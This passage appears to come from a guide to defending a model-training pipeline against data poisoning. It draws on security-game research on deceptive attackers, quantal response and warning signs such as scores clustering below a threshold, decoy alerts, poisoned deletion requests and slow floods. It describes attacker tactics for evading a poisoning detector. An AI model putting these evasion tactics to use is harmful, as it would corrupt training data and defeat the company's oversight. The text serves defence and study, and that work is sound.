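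In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), Gan, Guo and colleagues studied this problem for a defender with too few guards to protect every target. In their example, one guard protects either target A or target B, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B, but can pretend to value both at 1.

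| | Defender learns the truth | Attacker feigns equal interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guard protects A | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that the guard protects B | 25% | 50% |
| Attacker's average gain from attacking A | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Defender's average loss | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The defender could have chosen the 50–50 split without learning anything, because it is her maximin strategy, which minimizes her worst-case loss. Gan and colleagues prove that leading the defender to a maximin strategy is always among the attacker's best options. The attacker can usually do this by pretending to gain whatever the defender loses. Deception can therefore make learning useless, but it can't raise the defender's loss above the maximin level.

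The proposed remedy is for the defender to stop following the learned preferences exactly. Suppose she lowers B's protection to 49% whenever the attacker seems to value both targets equally. An attacker who keeps pretending to value them equally then has to attack B, because someone with those preferences would find it slightly better. He gains 0.51 on average, less than the 0.75 he would get by behaving honestly.

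The defender commits to a policy for responding to each set of preferences an attacker might show. Gan and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst-case ratio of what she gets to what she would get from an honest attacker. When the possible attackers form a finite list, their algorithm finds this policy quickly, and the attacker then has no reason to lie. For other cases, they suggest a simpler policy. When several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the defender randomly chooses which one to make slightly more attractive, so the attacker can't count on her choosing the most useful one.

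In simulations with random preferences, these policies helped very little. They helped much more when the list of possible attackers always included one who gains exactly what the defender loses, because other attackers could then imitate that one, and a defender who ignored the deception did much worse. The best policy recovered most of the loss in many games. The model assumes that the attacker keeps pretending forever, and it ignores losses while the defender is still learning.

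The company's threshold of 2.1 is fairly safe from this kind of deception, because the company assumes that the attacker gains whatever the company loses. But an attacker could mislead the company about the amount of poison by holding back for a few months. If the company concluded that only one batch in 1,000 was poisoned and raised the threshold to 2.95, an attacker who then returned and sent one poisoned batch a day would cost it $12,400 a day instead of $9,900.

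### Attackers who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that attackers always choose their best option. Quantal response is a model of attackers who choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option i is

e^(λ × Uᵢ) / (e^(λ × U₁) + e^(λ × U₂) + …),

where Uᵢ is the expected gain from option i and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to perfect rationality.

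Suppose an attacker facing the threshold of 2.1 can choose strengths of 1, 2 or 3, and λ is 0.5 with gains measured in thousands of dollars. The attacker chooses strength 1 about 29% of the time, strength 2 about 61%, and strength 3 about 10%. The expected damage is $6,800, compared with $7,600 if the attacker always chose strength 2. Because the attacker gains what the company loses, the attacker's mistakes can only reduce the company's loss, so it is cautious to assume a perfectly rational attacker.

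An attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender when the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. In Gan and colleagues' example, the defender protects target A 75% of the time and target B 25%. This makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender counts on an attack on A. If the attacker picks at random, half of the attacks hit the poorly protected B, and the defender's average loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Against an attacker with λ = 2, her best strategy is to protect A about 63% of the time, which reduces her loss to 0.44.

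Experiments with people give some support for modelling mistakes, but the choice of model matters. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), Pita, John and colleagues had 363 people play 8,823 games in which they attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards. They compared quantal response with a rule that doesn't model the attacker's decisions but ensures that an attacker's mistake can't reduce the defender's payoff by more than it reduces the attacker's. The rule matched or beat quantal response in over 90% of 104 settings. They warn that quantal response's parameter, λ, is hard to estimate when data on attackers are scarce.

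*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) then changed the quantal response model by replacing the expected gain with a weighted sum of the reward, the penalty and the chance that a guard protects the target. The new model fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 settings, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. A defence based on it beat Pita and colleagues' rule in 13 of 22 settings and lost in one. Against intelligence experts, it also beat a defence that assumed perfect rationality. But after Nguyen and colleagues added the same weighted sum to Pita and colleagues' rule and tuned it better, the defence based on the new model won in only five settings and lost in three.

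*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) reports that there is still no consensus on which model best describes human mistakes. Quantal response, one such model, is most useful when people choose their attacks by judgement, the defender has records of many such choices, and the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. A poisoner who uses a program to find the best attack makes fewer of these mistakes, so the tester should still try to find the best attack.

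### Signs to watch in operation

Attackers' tactics and honest data both change after a test. The table lists four signs that a trigger may be under attack. For each sign, it gives an innocent explanation and a check that helps tell whether the cause is an attack.

| Sign | Possible attack | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores gather just below the threshold | Someone adjusts poison to pass | Honest data have become more unusual | See whether the excess stops at the threshold, then audit some of these batches |
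| Alerts rise without confirmed poison | Decoys | Honest data have changed, or a new group of contributors has joined | Compare new accounts with contributors whose data the company has already audited |
| Retrain intervals get shorter | Poisoned deletion requests | A change to the model has made every deletion add more to the error bound | Measure how much each request adds, account by account |
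| The backlog grows | A slow flood | Staff are away, or audits take longer | Count new alerts and completed audits separately |

An excess of scores just below the threshold is easier to see in a single account than across all accounts. In 30 days, about 110 clean batches score between 1.6 and 2.1, and chance can move this number by 20 either way. An attacker who scores drafts before sending one full-strength batch a day adds only about 17. But an honest account that sends one batch a day has only about one score in this range in 30 days, so 17 from a single account would stand out. An attacker can hide the excess by using many accounts, and the company then has to rely on random audits below the threshold. Honest contributors may also learn to tidy their data until it passes, so the company has to use the audits to check whether the batches contain poison.

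A rise in alerts often has an innocent cause. If honest scores rise by 0.3 on average, the number of clean batches above 2.1 doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 a day. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, while 49% correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business reason. If scores rise equally among contributors the company has already audited, the data have probably changed. If the rise comes mostly from new accounts, it could be a flood or a new kind of contributor, and the company should find out whether the accounts belong to different people. It should also give the auditors some known poison to check whether they catch it.

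For certified removal, the retrain interval is measured in deletion requests, so receiving more requests doesn't shorten it. A smaller penalty on large weights does shorten it, but then nearly everyone's deletions add more to the error bound, whereas in the slow-down attack only the attacker's requests add unusually large amounts. One request that adds a large amount is weak evidence of an attack, because it can come from an honest contributor. Several such requests from accounts that joined shortly before the last training run are more suspicious.

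With about two alerts a day and capacity for six audits, the company shouldn't have a lasting backlog. If one forms while staff are completing as many audits as usual, alerts have risen, and the company should check which accounts they came from. If staff are completing fewer audits, the cause may be holidays or harder cases, but the company should still check the accounts in case an attacker is exploiting the delay.
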